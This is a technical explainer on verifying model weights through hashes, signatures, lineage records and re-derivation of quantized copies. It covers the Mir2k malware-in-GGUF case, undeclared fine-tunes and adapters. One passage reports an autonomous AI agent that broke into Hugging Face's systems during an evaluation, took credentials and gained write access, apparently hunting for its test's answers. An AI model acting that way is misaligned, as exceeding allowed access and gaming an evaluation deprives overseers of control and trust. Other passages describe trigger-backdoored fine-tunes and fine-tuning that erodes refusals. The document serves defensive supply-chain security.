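A mismatch at download often has an ordinary cause, such as a broken connection. Downloading the files again usually shows whether that is the case. If the second copy produces the expected values, the first was damaged. If both copies produce the same unexpected value, the cause is almost certainly not damage, because random errors would not produce the same file twice. The source must then be offering files that differ from the expected ones, and the organization should ask the developer about them through a channel other than the hub.

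Reference hashes vary in quality. Dell Enterprise Hub, a catalog of models packaged for Dell's hardware, publishes a SHA-384 hash of the manifest for each container image, a software bundle that a server can run as a unit. It also signs the images, so a customer can check both the contents and the signer. These hashes cover only what the image contains, so weights that a container downloads when it starts need a separate check. Many smaller publishers offer no signed manifest. An organization then has no independent hash to compare with its first download, and can only test the files and record their hashes for later comparisons.

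The check at promotion is whether the registry's copy is the one that passed the tests. The developer's manifest is no longer the right reference, because the organization may have changed the model on purpose after downloading it. Suppose Northgate's program finds a new hash value for the third weight file, while the other eight files match. Northgate can restore the approved file and continue. If a colleague improved the model and wants to keep the change, the files have to go through approval as a new version. Nobody should clear the alarm by entering the new hash value under version 1.2.0, because that would make the swapped file part of the approved version.

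Automated tools can make this mistake without anyone noticing. Some pipelines generate a new AI SBOM for every build and compute the model's hash value from whatever files they find. If somebody has swapped the checkpoint, the pipeline records the hash value of the swapped files, so the new AI SBOM matches them. To detect the swap, the pipeline has to compare the new AI SBOM with the approved record before replacing that record.

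Checking the hash at loading comes closest to verifying what users receive, but it delays startup. A processor core that hashes 1.5 GB per second needs ten seconds for a 15 GB checkpoint and more than eight minutes for a 750 GB one. Hashing several files in parallel shortens the wait. An organization that checks only when it installs a machine, and not at later restarts, misses every change made between the installation and the restart, and it saves little time if the model is small.

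The program usually reads each file once to hash it and again to load it, so anyone with write permission could also swap a file between the two reads. Making the folder read-only before the check stops everyone except the machine's administrators from doing this. It does not prevent changes in memory after loading.

Comparing hashes at download, promotion and loading also narrows down where a swap happened. If the files matched at download and promotion but not at loading, they changed between the registry and the serving machine. If only one machine out of forty reports a mismatch, the registry's copy is probably intact and the investigation can start with that machine. An organization that checks only at loading can tell that the files are wrong but has to search the whole path from the hub to the server.

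### Keeping the reference out of the attacker's reach

An attacker who can change both the model files and the reference hashes can make them match, whatever the hash algorithm. This can happen, for example, when the hashes are kept in the model's own folder. The security of the check therefore depends on how hard it is to edit the place where the reference is stored.

By this standard, several common arrangements are weak. If a checksum file is in the same repository as the model, an intruder with a stolen password can change both. The hashes on a hub's web page come from the same company as the files, so they can reveal a damaged download but don't protect against an intruder who controls the hub. Many registries store the hash in a database that their own administrators can edit. Northgate would do better to keep its record in a system with different administrators and let the deployment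 pipeline read the record but not change it.

Signing the manifest prevents forgery, but it doesn't stop an attacker from restoring an older version of the model. Suppose version 1.1.0 of Northgate's model had a serious fault, which version 1.2.0 corrected. An attacker could restore the 1.1.0 files along with their manifest. The signature would be valid, because Northgate did sign that manifest, and every hash value would match. To prevent this, Northgate can store the overall hash value for version 1.2.0, 8c41d7e2…, in its deployment settings and have the checking program reject any other manifest, even a signed one.

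The checking program needs the same protection as the record, because an attacker who can edit it can make it report a match every time. The check at promotion should therefore run on a machine that the people and programs writing to the registry do not control. A check on the serving machine gives weaker protection, because an administrator of that machine can alter both the model and the checking program. It can still detect accidental changes and swaps by anyone with fewer rights.

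Recording a reference hash before an attack also protects it from the attacker. An intruder who breaks into a hub in July can change the hashes it displays, but cannot alter a value that a customer wrote down in June. Even a small company that downloads unsigned public models can get this protection by recording their hashes on the first day.

### The Mir2k files of November 2026

In late November 2026, someone using the Hugging Face account Mir2k rewrote two models a few days after uploading them. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) reports scanning all 3,273,389 of the site's public model repositories on 26 November and finding five with malicious GGUF files. Two belonged to Mir2k and three to an account called timdedid.

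By 27 November the five repositories had 2,428 downloads. The headline treats these as victims, but Düzgün notes in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Mir2k's two models accounted for 1,946 of the downloads, according to figures in ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026). Nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected.

Five repositories out of 3.27 million is about one in 650,000, but this rate is weak evidence of how often swaps happen. The scan checked for suspicious chat templates and hidden data in model files. It could not have detected a publisher exchanging one set of weights for another, because both would look like ordinary weights.

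*Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), an article from the German AI site KIberblick, reports that Mir2k uploaded the files on 22 and 24 November with clean chat templates. Each file already contained a malicious Windows program after the end of the model data. Programs that run GGUF models read only the parts that the file's header points to, so they ignored the extra bytes and the models worked normally. On 26 November, Mir2k rewrote the chat templates, which made the models' answers include text that could lead a user to start the hidden program. Loading the model was not enough to start it.

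Mir2k changed the bytes of the model files but kept the models' names. This was a swap, even though the weights stayed the same and the account's owner apparently made the change. ThreatRoundup adds that Mir2k replaced both chat templates twice that day. Because a GGUF file contains its chat template, each replacement changed the file's hash. The changes a user could detect by comparing hashes depended on when they had recorded theirs.

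| When the user recorded the hash value | Chat template in the recorded file | Hidden program in the recorded file | Comparison with a fresh download on 27 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 26 November | Clean | Present | Mismatch |
| Between the two rewrites on 26 November | Malicious | Present | Mismatch |
| After the second rewrite | Malicious | Present | Match |

A user who recorded the hash on 24 or 25 November and downloaded the model again on the 27th would have seen that the hashes didn't match, and could have kept the new file out of production. This check would not have required a scanner to recognize the attack or the user to know what a chat template was.

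But the same recorded value also matched a file that already contained the malicious program. If a company had approved the model on 25 November and kept its own copy, that copy would have passed every later check because it had not changed. The company would have avoided the new template, but the hidden program would have stayed on its servers, labelled "approved". KIberblick advises readers to record both the commit and the SHA-256 value of a model they have tested, and warns that an unchanged file may still be harmful.

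A mismatch at the source is still a good reason for the company to re-examine the copy it approved, rather than just reject the new one. A publisher who quietly inserts malicious instructions into a model has probably not been honest about the earlier version either.

Companies that hash only the tables of weights would have missed both the new template and the hidden program. Düzgün points out that nobody can append a program to a Safetensors file this way, because the loading software rejects files containing anything beyond the declared tables. A malicious chat template still works with Safetensors releases, where the template is usually a separate file.

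A hash value can identify a file under different names, as with the timdedid models. ThreatRoundup reports that the models in the three timdedid repositories were identical byte for byte despite their different names, so they all have the same hash value. On 29 November, after Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, KIberblick found another copy on Ollama, a different site for sharing models. KIberblick requested the list of files and hash values without downloading the model, and the SHA-256 value matched that of the malicious file in Düzgün's analysis. By then the copy had been downloaded 173 times.

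### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

Mir2k changed only its own models, but an intruder inside the hub could in principle change anyone's. This became a practical concern in July 2026, when an autonomous AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems and obtained credentials for several internal services. Five days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI announced that its models had caused it during an internal evaluation, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

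Anyone who had downloaded a model from the site needed to know whether the agent had altered any files. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the company had found "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models". It made a stronger claim about the company's own software, stating that the company had verified its container images and published packages as clean. The disclosure does not describe the method behind either claim.

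On 27 July Hugging Face followed up with a detailed technical account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). A summary by noze, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, explains the stronger claim. The agent had gained write access to source code, but a review found no unauthorized commits, and the published images and packages matched their expected digests (hash values). The summary also relays the company's conclusion that the intrusion did not affect the public models, but reports no hash comparison for them.

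*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* recommends distinguishing between whether the agent had access to something, whether it had permission to change it, and whether it did change it. Hugging Face's statement about the models, "no evidence of tampering", concerns the last of these. It is weaker than proof that every file is unchanged, and its value depends on how thoroughly the company looked. There is no sign that the statement was wrong. The agent seems to have been looking for the answers to its test, and replacing other people's models would not have helped it find them.

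Users with earlier hash values did not have to rely on the statement. The agent entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July and lost access on the 13th. Someone who had recorded a model's hash values in June could check it as follows:

1. Find the commit from which the June files came.
2. Download every file of that commit again into an empty folder. The download software often keeps old copies on the user's machine, and if it reuses one of those, the user only compares the June files with themselves.
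3. Recompute the hash values with the algorithm in the record.
4. Compare them with the June values, including the list of file names.

Looking up the values displayed on the hub would be quicker but not an independent check, since an intruder with enough control could leave the old values on display and deliver different files. Ollama's list was sufficient for KIberblick's lookup because that lookup had a different purpose, which was to find a file already known to be malicious.

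If all the values match, the user knows that the hub now delivers the same files as in June, even if they changed in between. If the values differ and the user requested the files by a moving label, the publisher may have released an update, which the repository's history should show. A fixed commit should never yield different files, so a repeated mismatch would be a serious warning, and the user should report it to the publisher and the hub.

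Even when it succeeds, the check covers only the models that this user had recorded and only the files the hub delivers on the day of the second download. If an intruder replaced a file on 12 July and restored it on 13 July, a download in August would show no difference. A company that downloaded a model on either day should therefore hash the copy it received and compare the hash with an earlier record.

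Users without earlier hash values could check the files against the developer's manifest if it had been signed before the intrusion. They could also ask another organization they trusted, if it had recorded the same commit in June. Users with neither option had to rely on what Hugging Face told them.

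## Undeclared fine-tunes

Recorded hashes protect users against intruders and also reveal when someone authorized to train a model did so without recording the result. If the unrecorded model runs in production, it is an undeclared fine-tune, even if it works better than the approved model and nobody meant any harm.

New system prompts, document retrieval or a change of hosting can alter a system's behavior without changing its weights, as Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Models don't have passports*, a study by Cisco and the model-fingerprinting company VAIL. These changes are not fine-tunes, but they need their own records.

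### Four hard cases

The simplest case is an experiment that nobody switched off. Suppose an engineer at Northgate fine-tunes Claims Assistant 1.2.0 on a few thousand newer replies, sends a tenth of customers' questions to the fine-tuned model, and then moves to another team. A year later, the trial is still running under the approved model's name. A hash comparison detects this only if it covers the machines that serve the trial. Cisco writes that organizations often keep no clear record of how they fine-tuned downloaded models, and Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) also describes such records as rare. Neither gives a figure, so it is hard to judge how common the problem is.

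A supplier's silent update is harder to classify. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months. Customers could notice the change in the answers but could not tell whether it came from further training, a new system prompt or a cheaper way of running the model. If it came from further training, they were using a fine-tune that no customer had on record. Customers who never receive the model files cannot compare hashes, so they have to rely on the supplier's notices or on tests of the answers.

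In the third case, a seller does not name the model it started from. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2 in March 2026. It had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but VentureBeat reported that the announcement did not mention Kimi K2.5. Within hours, a developer found a model identifier in Cursor's network traffic that pointed to Kimi. Cursor then confirmed the connection, and one of its vice presidents said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model had gone into the base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 and describes two phases of further training, the second of which updated all the weights.

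Composer 2 is a fine-tune, regardless of how much of the computing Cursor did itself. Cursor knew this, but its customers could record only the product's name, not its parent model. Comparing hashes would not have helped even a customer who had the files, because they were the files Cursor intended to deliver. The customer would have needed a lineage entry identifying the parent model.

A hostile fine-tune trains the model to misbehave, often only when a certain trigger appears in the input. Chang and colleagues cite experiments in which such behavior survived later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, so a company cannot count on training it away. Ordinary tests may also miss it if they never include the trigger. A hash comparison still detects the changed files if the attacker altered them after the company recorded the hashes of the approved versions.

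### What a changed hash leaves open

Training adjusts weights, so a full fine-tune changes the weight files and their hash values. Rounding to 16 bits erases very small adjustments, so many weights may stay the same. But the hash values would stay the same only if every one of the billions of weights did, and the result would then be the old model.

Fine-tuning can change some layers much more than others. *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, by the Korean company Sionic AI, compares only the normalization weights of INTELLECT-3 and its parent, Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5-Air. These weights are short lists of factors that rescale the signal at each layer. Fine-tuning had changed 96% of them in early layers but only about 0.1% in deep ones, where the average difference was around a millionth.

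The company cannot learn any of this from the new hash value, nor can it learn who did the training. For that, it has to check the registry's access logs and the history of its training jobs. If a colleague says that she only repeated the approved training run, the company cannot use the hash to confirm it. Her files will almost certainly have a different hash even if she is telling the truth, because training does not reproduce a checkpoint bit for bit.

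### Harmless training data can weaken refusals

A hash also cannot show whether the model is still safe to use. Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested how well these refusals survive further training on ordinary data. They made 138 fine-tunes of eight chat models, 120 with LoRA adapters and 18 by full fine-tuning. Each run lasted 200 steps, or 1,600 examples for the adapters. Three of the five datasets contained general instructions or programming tasks with answers, and the other two contained school mathematics problems and medical exam questions.

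Cao and colleagues then gave every model 288 harmful requests, and another language model judged whether each answer complied. The ranges below cover the different datasets and repeated runs.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Adapter, mathematics or medical data | Adapter, instruction data | Full fine-tune, instruction data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 0.3–1.4% | 34.0–59.0% | 53.5–84.4% |
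| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 1.4–3.8% | 23.3–33.7% | 40.6–70.8% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 21.9–28.1% | 46.2–91.7% | Not tested |

Before fine-tuning, Llama refused one request for instructions on robbing a bank, and it refused again after training on the mathematics problems. After training on general instructions, it started to plan the robbery, although nothing in the training data suggested that robbing banks was acceptable.

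Of the 138 fine-tunes, 84 raised compliance with harmful requests by at least 10 percentage points. The mathematics and medical data were mostly harmless, but the mathematics problems raised OLMo-2-13B's compliance by 23 to 35 points. Runs that used the same model and data but different random seeds differed by up to 26 points, so a company that repeats a training run also has to repeat the safety tests.

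*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B became substantially less safe after adapter training on the same mathematics dataset that Cao and colleagues found harmless for this model. Different training settings or tests may explain the disagreement, but it is a reason not to judge a fine-tune by the topic of its data. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) cites earlier work in which the rate of unsafe answers sometimes peaked after as few as 100 training examples.

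Cao and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the original models' internal states and applied them to the fine-tunes. The classifiers could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones in every fine-tune, so the models had kept the distinction even though they refused less often. Their largest model had 32 billion weights, and it is uncertain how far the numbers carry over to models many times that size. A hash comparison cannot distinguish the harmless mathematics fine-tune from the dangerous instruction fine-tune, so an organization that finds a mismatch should rerun its safety tests.

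### The adapter gap

Most of the fine-tunes in this experiment were adapters. Because an adapter leaves the base files unchanged, a program that checks only those files reports a match, even though users are getting answers from a different model.

An adapter's size depends on its rank, the narrow dimension of the two thin tables B and A. Cao and colleagues used a rank of 16. For a 4,096 × 4,096 table of weights, B and A then contain 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers each, or 131,072 together. An adapter for 64 such tables, for instance two in each of 32 layers, has 64 × 131,072 = 8,388,608 numbers, which take up about 17 MB at 16 bits each. The files of a base model with eight billion weights take up about 16 GB, nearly a thousand times as much.

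If the adapter is in the model's own folder, a check for added files will find it. But serving programs can usually load an adapter from any folder named in their settings. Northgate's model folder could match its manifest while the start command attaches an adapter from another folder. The checking program has to read those settings and compare the hash of every adapter named there with the record. Some serving programs can also attach an adapter after they start, which only a check of the running model can detect.

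The gap closes if an engineer adds the adapter permanently to the base weights, because the ordinary comparison then fails as it should.

### Recording adapters, merged models and parents

Each adapter needs its own entry in the record, with a name, a version and a hash. The hash should cover the adapter's settings file as well as its weights, because the settings determine how strongly the adapter acts on the base model. The entry should also identify the base checkpoint by its hash. Cesarano and Monperrus warn that no dependency tool tracks which base an adapter belongs to. An engineer who updates the base may therefore leave an old adapter attached to the wrong weights without getting a warning.

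Merged models need entries too. Engineers produce them by permanently adding an adapter to its base model or by combining the weights of several fine-tunes. The result has new files and more than one parent, so the lineage field must have room for several names.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group provides most of what is needed. Besides the entries for lineage and producers, its template defines two relationships between components: one can include another, or be "largely derived from" it. If Northgate trained an adapter for replies in Spanish and later merged it, the entries could look like this, again with made-up hash values:

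| Entry | Hash value | Relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5b1e90c7… | No parent |
| Claims Assistant 1.2.0 | 8c41d7e2… | Largely derived from the base model, 5b1e90c7… |
| Spanish adapter 0.3 | 27fa6b10… | Trained on Claims Assistant 1.2.0, 8c41d7e2…, and approved only for use with it |
| Claims Assistant 1.3.0 (merged) | e4093dcb… | Largely derived from 8c41d7e2… and 27fa6b10… |
| Spanish claims service | None of its own | Includes 8c41d7e2… and 27fa6b10… |

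The last row describes a running service, and the checking program compares that row with the server's settings. An adapter that appears in the settings but not in the row is undeclared.

Chang and colleagues suggest that a model's bill of materials could also list the models that generated its training data or served as its teachers. Those models can influence its behavior even if they share no weights with it.

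### Comparing the weights after a mismatch

If Northgate has kept a copy of the approved files, it can find out much more about a mismatch than the hash values reveal. A program can compare the old and new files without running either model:

1. List the tables of weights in both versions, with their names, shapes and number types. Different number types suggest a quantized copy, which needs a different kind of comparison.
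2. Subtract each approved table from its counterpart, then count how many values changed and by how much.
3. Check which tables changed, and whether the differences have a simple structure.

| What the comparison finds | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| No weight differs | Somebody repackaged the files or edited a header |
| One table differs, or very few | A targeted edit, like the one in PoisonGPT |
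| Only certain kinds of table differ, and each difference has a low rank | Somebody merged an adapter |
| Most tables differ slightly | A full fine-tune |
| Corresponding tables are unrelated | A different model |

The third row follows from how LoRA works. If the adapter's rank is 16, the product BA has a rank of at most 16, whereas the difference left by a full fine-tune usually has a much higher rank. Rounding slightly obscures this pattern when the engineer saves the merged weights.

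Deciding whether two tables are unrelated requires a measure of similarity, and a poor one can lead to a false accusation. On 1 January 2026 the head of Sionic AI claimed that Solar Open 100B, a model from the Korean company Upstage, derived from GLM-4.5-Air, citing a 96.8% similarity between some of the two models' normalization weights. The claim was serious because Upstage was taking part in a government project that required teams to train their models from scratch. The next day Upstage presented its training logs and checkpoints at a public session, as Digital Today reported. The accuser apologized on 3 January, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*.

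The accusation relied on cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers, a and b, point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Normalization weights are mostly positive, so almost any two lists of them point in roughly the same direction. For example, the lists (0.9, 1.1, 0.9, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.1, 0.9, 0.9) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although the ups and downs in one are unrelated to those in the other. The Pearson correlation, which uses the same formula but first subtracts each list's average (here 1), is 0.

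Sionic AI later repeated its analysis with both measures and added other pairs of models for comparison. The pairs that include GLM-4.5-Air gave these results:

| Pair | Relationship | Cosine similarity | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air and INTELLECT-3 | Parent and fine-tune | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GLM-4.5-Air and Solar Open 100B | The disputed pair | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| GLM-4.5-Air and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE | Independent models | 0.99 | 0.02 |

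The independent Microsoft model was closer to GLM-4.5-Air in cosine similarity than Solar was. An investigator should therefore always run the same measurement on models known to be unrelated. Sionic AI also concluded that normalization weights alone, a tiny fraction of a model, cannot show whether one model descends from another.

### Tests of common ancestry

Investigators can compare a model directly with its parent only if they know which model that is. Provenance tests help when they don't, or when they doubt the supplier's account. Cisco released one such test, the Model Provenance Kit, as free software at the end of April 2026. The program first compares the two models' configurations. If that comparison is inconclusive, it computes five measures from the weights, such as the correlation between corresponding layers, and combines them into a score between 0 and 1. It can also search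 for likely ancestors in a database of about 150 base models.

Cisco tested the program on 111 pairs of models, 55 of them related, and it classified 107 pairs correctly. It recognized all the ordinary fine-tunes and quantized copies. The four errors involved drastic rebuilding, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to four layers or replacing a model's whole vocabulary before further training.

The program's documentation, Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit*, gives two reasons for caution. Cisco set the relative importance of the five measures using a 111-pair benchmark, apparently the same one, so the program may do worse on unfamiliar models. The program also reports a "Confirmed Match" based on configurations alone if they match closely enough, so a fine-tune and an independently trained model with the same architecture could both get this result. The separate identity score is more useful for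 investigating a mismatch because it depends only on the weights.

*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) describes another test that needs only the weights. It separated related from unrelated models perfectly on small benchmarks and correctly classified ten public LLaMA-2 checkpoints, three related and seven unrelated. The paper treats distilled models, which learn from another model's outputs, as unrelated to their teachers, whereas Cisco's published definition of model provenance counts distillation as descent. Two tests using these different definitions can therefore give different answers for the same pair of models without any measurement error.

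Most such tests show that two models are related but not which came first. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) solves this with a third model from the same family. Suppose that A and B are independent fine-tunes of a parent P. The changes from P to A and from P to B usually point in unrelated directions, so their cosine similarity is close to 0. The changes from A to P and from A to B both undo A's training, so their directions partly agree. If both fine-tunes changed the weights by the same amount in unrelated directions, the similarity measured from A is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The test picks the model with the lower similarity as the parent.

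On 176 language-model checkpoints from 16 families, this method identified the parent correctly in 95.3% of decisions. Using every available third model instead of one raised the figure above 99%. The method struggles when the fine-tune changed much less than the third model did, which may well be true of a colleague's short training run. Li and colleagues took the correct answers from the models' Hugging Face descriptions, which may contain mistakes. They also did not test models whose makers had tried to disguise them. Cisco expects such attempts, such as rewriting the metadata, replacing the tokenizer or making several changes in a row.

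Similar behavior is weaker evidence of descent than similar weights. Chang and colleagues studied NVIDIA's Nemotron models, some of which descend from Alibaba's Qwen models. When they compared weights, Qwen models made up 20.9% of these descendants' closest neighbors, compared with 12.0% of the whole catalog. For the Nemotron models that NVIDIA had trained from its own weights, the share was 11.9%, about what chance would produce. But when they compared behavior, Qwen models made up 20.4% of the neighbors of even those models, against an expected 14.9%. This may be because NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data.

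Cisco recommends treating two models as unrelated unless official documentation, a comparison of the checkpoints or an authoritative outside analysis establishes the link. This makes sense before a public accusation, as the Upstage dispute illustrates. An organization should be stricter on its own servers and keep an unexplained model out of production until someone can account for it. It should do this even when the similarity score is high, because the fine-tuned Llama that produced a plan for a bank robbery would probably score as very similar to the one that refused.

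## Quantized and converted copies that fail an honest comparison

An unexplained file in production may also be the approved model in another form. A quantized copy stores different bytes from the original, so its hash cannot match. Converting a model from Safetensors to GGUF also changes the hash, even if every weight keeps its 16 bits.

This weakens the protection that model signing offers. Developers who use the signature format that Maruseac and colleagues describe usually sign the full-precision files they release, but many users run a 4-bit copy made by a volunteer or another company. These users cannot use the developer's signature to verify the copy they run.

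Comparing the copy with another publisher's copy of the same model rarely helps. Wang and Buyya (2026, *EvoCache*) examined the 1,000 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and found that 61 of the 100 most popular language models were available from at least two publishers. In 738 cases, different publishers offered the same model with the same type of quantization, but in 724 of these (98.1%) they had no identical file in common. Publishers may legitimately choose different calibration data, store some tables of weights with more bits than others, or arrange the file differently. Wang and Buyya also compared 23 pairs of copies with different calibration and found that typically 81% of the bytes they could line up were equal, despite the different hashes.

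### What the converter's signature proves

The person who made the copy, here called the converter, can also sign it. The signature shows who made the copy, but not that they made it from the developer's weights. A dishonest converter could fine-tune the model to recommend a certain company's products, quantize the result, and sign it under the original name, and the signature would still be valid.

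Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that no signature connects the original model to the quantized copy, because the developer signs the original and a stranger usually signs the copy. Developers can fix this by quantizing their models themselves and signing those copies too. Otherwise, users have to trust whoever converted the model or check the conversion.

### Repeating the conversion

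Re-derivation means repeating a conversion from its recorded inputs and comparing the result's hash with the published copy's hash. The idea comes from ordinary software, where independent programmers rebuild a program from its source code to check the version that people download. Debian, a Linux distribution, can reproduce over 96% of its packages this way.

Liu and Tsai write the conversion as

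Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

where Q is the quantized copy, T is the conversion, and the letters in brackets are the inputs. A checker runs T again with the same inputs to get a file Q′, and accepts the published copy if Q′ and Q have the same hash.

| Input | What it consists of | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| W, source weights | The full-precision file that the converter started from | The file itself, and its hash |
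| θ, recipe | The number type of each table of weights | The full list, since a label such as "Q4_K_M" leaves some choices open |
| C, calibration data | Statistics showing which weights matter most, collected by running the model on sample text | The exact file of statistics, called an importance matrix |
| M, other files | Tokenizer, chat template and metadata | The files |
| E, build environment | The release of the conversion program, the compiler and its settings, and the type of processor | A written record |

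A match is strong evidence of an honest conversion, because the checker produced the same bytes independently. Few users will want to repeat a conversion themselves, so Liu and Tsai propose that converters sign a manifest of their inputs and that volunteers publish their own results in a public log. One honest volunteer is enough to expose a false copy if the inputs allow only one correct output.

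### How a compiler setting changes the stored weights

That condition often fails. Liu and Tsai ran the same build of llama.cpp's conversion program ten times on the same machine and got the same file every time. But when they compiled the same source code for an arm64 Apple computer and an x86 Linux computer, the two programs produced different files for three of four quantization types.

The cause is a difference in rounding. Programs constantly compute a × b + c. Some processors do this in one step and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and computes 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. With two steps, it rounds the product 5.6088 to 5.61 and gets 0.01. With one step, it gets 0.0088.

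Differences in real programs are far smaller, but quantization can amplify them. The program stores each weight as a small whole number, called the code, and each block of weights shares a scale. Multiplying the code by the scale gives the approximate weight. The program tries several scales and keeps the one with the smallest error, so a tiny rounding difference can change which scale it keeps. For example, a weight of 0.350 divided by a scale of 0.0999 is about 3.504, which rounds to a code of 4, but with a scale of 0.1001 the result is about 3.497, which rounds to 3. The fourth type in the experiment involves no such search, and its files were identical.

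In a model with 1.5 billion weights, the choice of processor changed about 0.22% of the weights, most of them very slightly. Turning off floating-point contraction, a compiler setting, makes the program round in two steps everywhere, and all four types then came out identical on both machines.

This portable setting barely reduced quality in Liu and Tsai's test. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, rose from 10.744 to 10.750. That 0.06% increase is within the margin of error, though they tested only one model and one quantization type. A proposal to make the setting standard in llama.cpp was still open in September 2026.

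### What 198 popular repositories record

To find out how many public copies an outsider could check, Liu and Tsai took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two contained no GGUF weights, leaving 198 from 61 publishers. For each one, they examined a representative file's header, the list of other files, and the model card (the publisher's description page).

None of the 198 copies came with enough information to meet Liu and Tsai's requirements for re-derivation. All of them lacked a complete description of the build environment. GGUF has no standard field for this, so Liu and Tsai searched the model cards as well as the headers. Nineteen cards gave the llama.cpp release, but none gave the compiler, the processor type or the setting for floating-point contraction.

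The source weights and calibration data were much easier to find. Liu and Tsai count 148 repositories (75%) for which both were available. This is an upper bound because it includes repositories whose declared parent model has public weights, which are the wrong starting point if the quantized model is a fine-tune of that parent. If the repository must include its own full-precision GGUF file, the number falls to 111 (56%).

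The result of zero depends partly on definitions. A checker can try likely build environments until one produces the right hash, and Liu and Tsai show that this would have worked for at least three of the 198 files. Nobody knows how many of the others could be matched this way. Liu and Tsai also required a record of the build environment for every file, although 44 of the 198 use formats for which nobody has shown that the environment matters.

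### The trial with eight files

Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files from four of these repositories, all by one publisher who discloses more than most. The publisher had named the llama.cpp release and uploaded the full-precision weights and the importance matrix. In their first attempt, Liu and Tsai used only these and the standard recipe for each quantization type. In the second, they copied the exact recipe from each published file's header and used the portable compiler setting.

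| Files | From the published information alone | On x86, with the missing settings | On arm64, with the missing settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Qwen3.5 models, 4-bit | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Three Qwen3.5 models, 8-bit | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4-bit | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 8-bit | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Total | 1 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

They compared the weight tensors rather than whole files because the conversion program writes the importance matrix's local file path into the header.

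The recipe made the largest difference. The publisher had kept certain tables at higher precision than the "Q4_K_M" label implies, and no model card mentioned this. Using the full recipe reproduced all 23 of the publisher's quantized versions of the smallest model, while using the label alone reproduced none. The same approach worked on x86 for both files of an IBM Granite model.

The two extra failures on arm64 are harmless. Those files contain blocks in which every weight is zero, and the two kinds of processor store different codes for those blocks, so the hashes differ even though the models are numerically the same.

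The 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-7B is a more serious case. Its publisher used an older release of llama.cpp, which tailors the conversion program to the processor of the machine that compiles it. Liu and Tsai tried six builds, and the best reproduced 170 of the file's 339 tables. There is no reason to suspect the file, but nobody can confirm that it is genuine. A failed re-derivation therefore counts against a copy only if the checker matched the publisher's build environment.

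They also recomputed one importance matrix from the same text, but none of its 186 entries exactly matched the published ones. The typical difference was about one part in 18,000, yet quantizing with the recomputed matrix changed 141 of the model's 335 tables. The converter therefore has to supply the matrix itself, not just the calibration text.

The study tested only models with up to 14 billion weights, nearly all from the Qwen family, and ran every conversion on CPUs with llama.cpp. Popular GPU quantization methods, such as GPTQ and AWQ, may not give repeatable results. Re-derivation also usually starts from the converter's own full-precision GGUF file. Liu and Tsai traced that file back to the developer's release for only one repository, where the bytes matched.

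*Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) provides independent evidence that the method works, and shows that the result depends on which copy is used for comparison. Five quantized models in Ollama's official library had failed all 164 programming tasks in a test. An early version of the study found that they differed from other publishers' copies and concluded that the conversions were defective. Patodiya then rebuilt the five files from the original weights, using the recipe indicated by their metadata, and every table matched. The files had been converted faithfully, but the models failed because the recipe included no calibration. For three of them, adding an importance matrix raised the score from zero to between 76 and 113 tasks.

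So a checker has to use the same recipe before drawing conclusions from a difference. The order of the tables also matters. Patodiya's first comparison hashed them in file order and reported every honest rebuild as different. Comparing each table with the one of the same name fixed this.

### Accepting weights that are close enough

Honest copies often differ slightly, so one approach is to accept any copy whose weights are close to the expected ones. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), a single-author draft standard, does this. The converter signs a record containing the hashes of the source, the copy and the conversion program, along with the size of the rounding errors in each layer. Checkers reject copies whose errors exceed a set limit.

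The record is useful, but the limit is a weak defense. It has to allow honest differences between builds, so an attacker can make changes of the same size. Liu and Tsai set their limit just high enough to pass every honest pair of builds they had. They calculated that an attacker could still alter almost 0.2% of a model's 4-bit weights at random without exceeding it, or about two million weights in the 1.5-billion-weight model.

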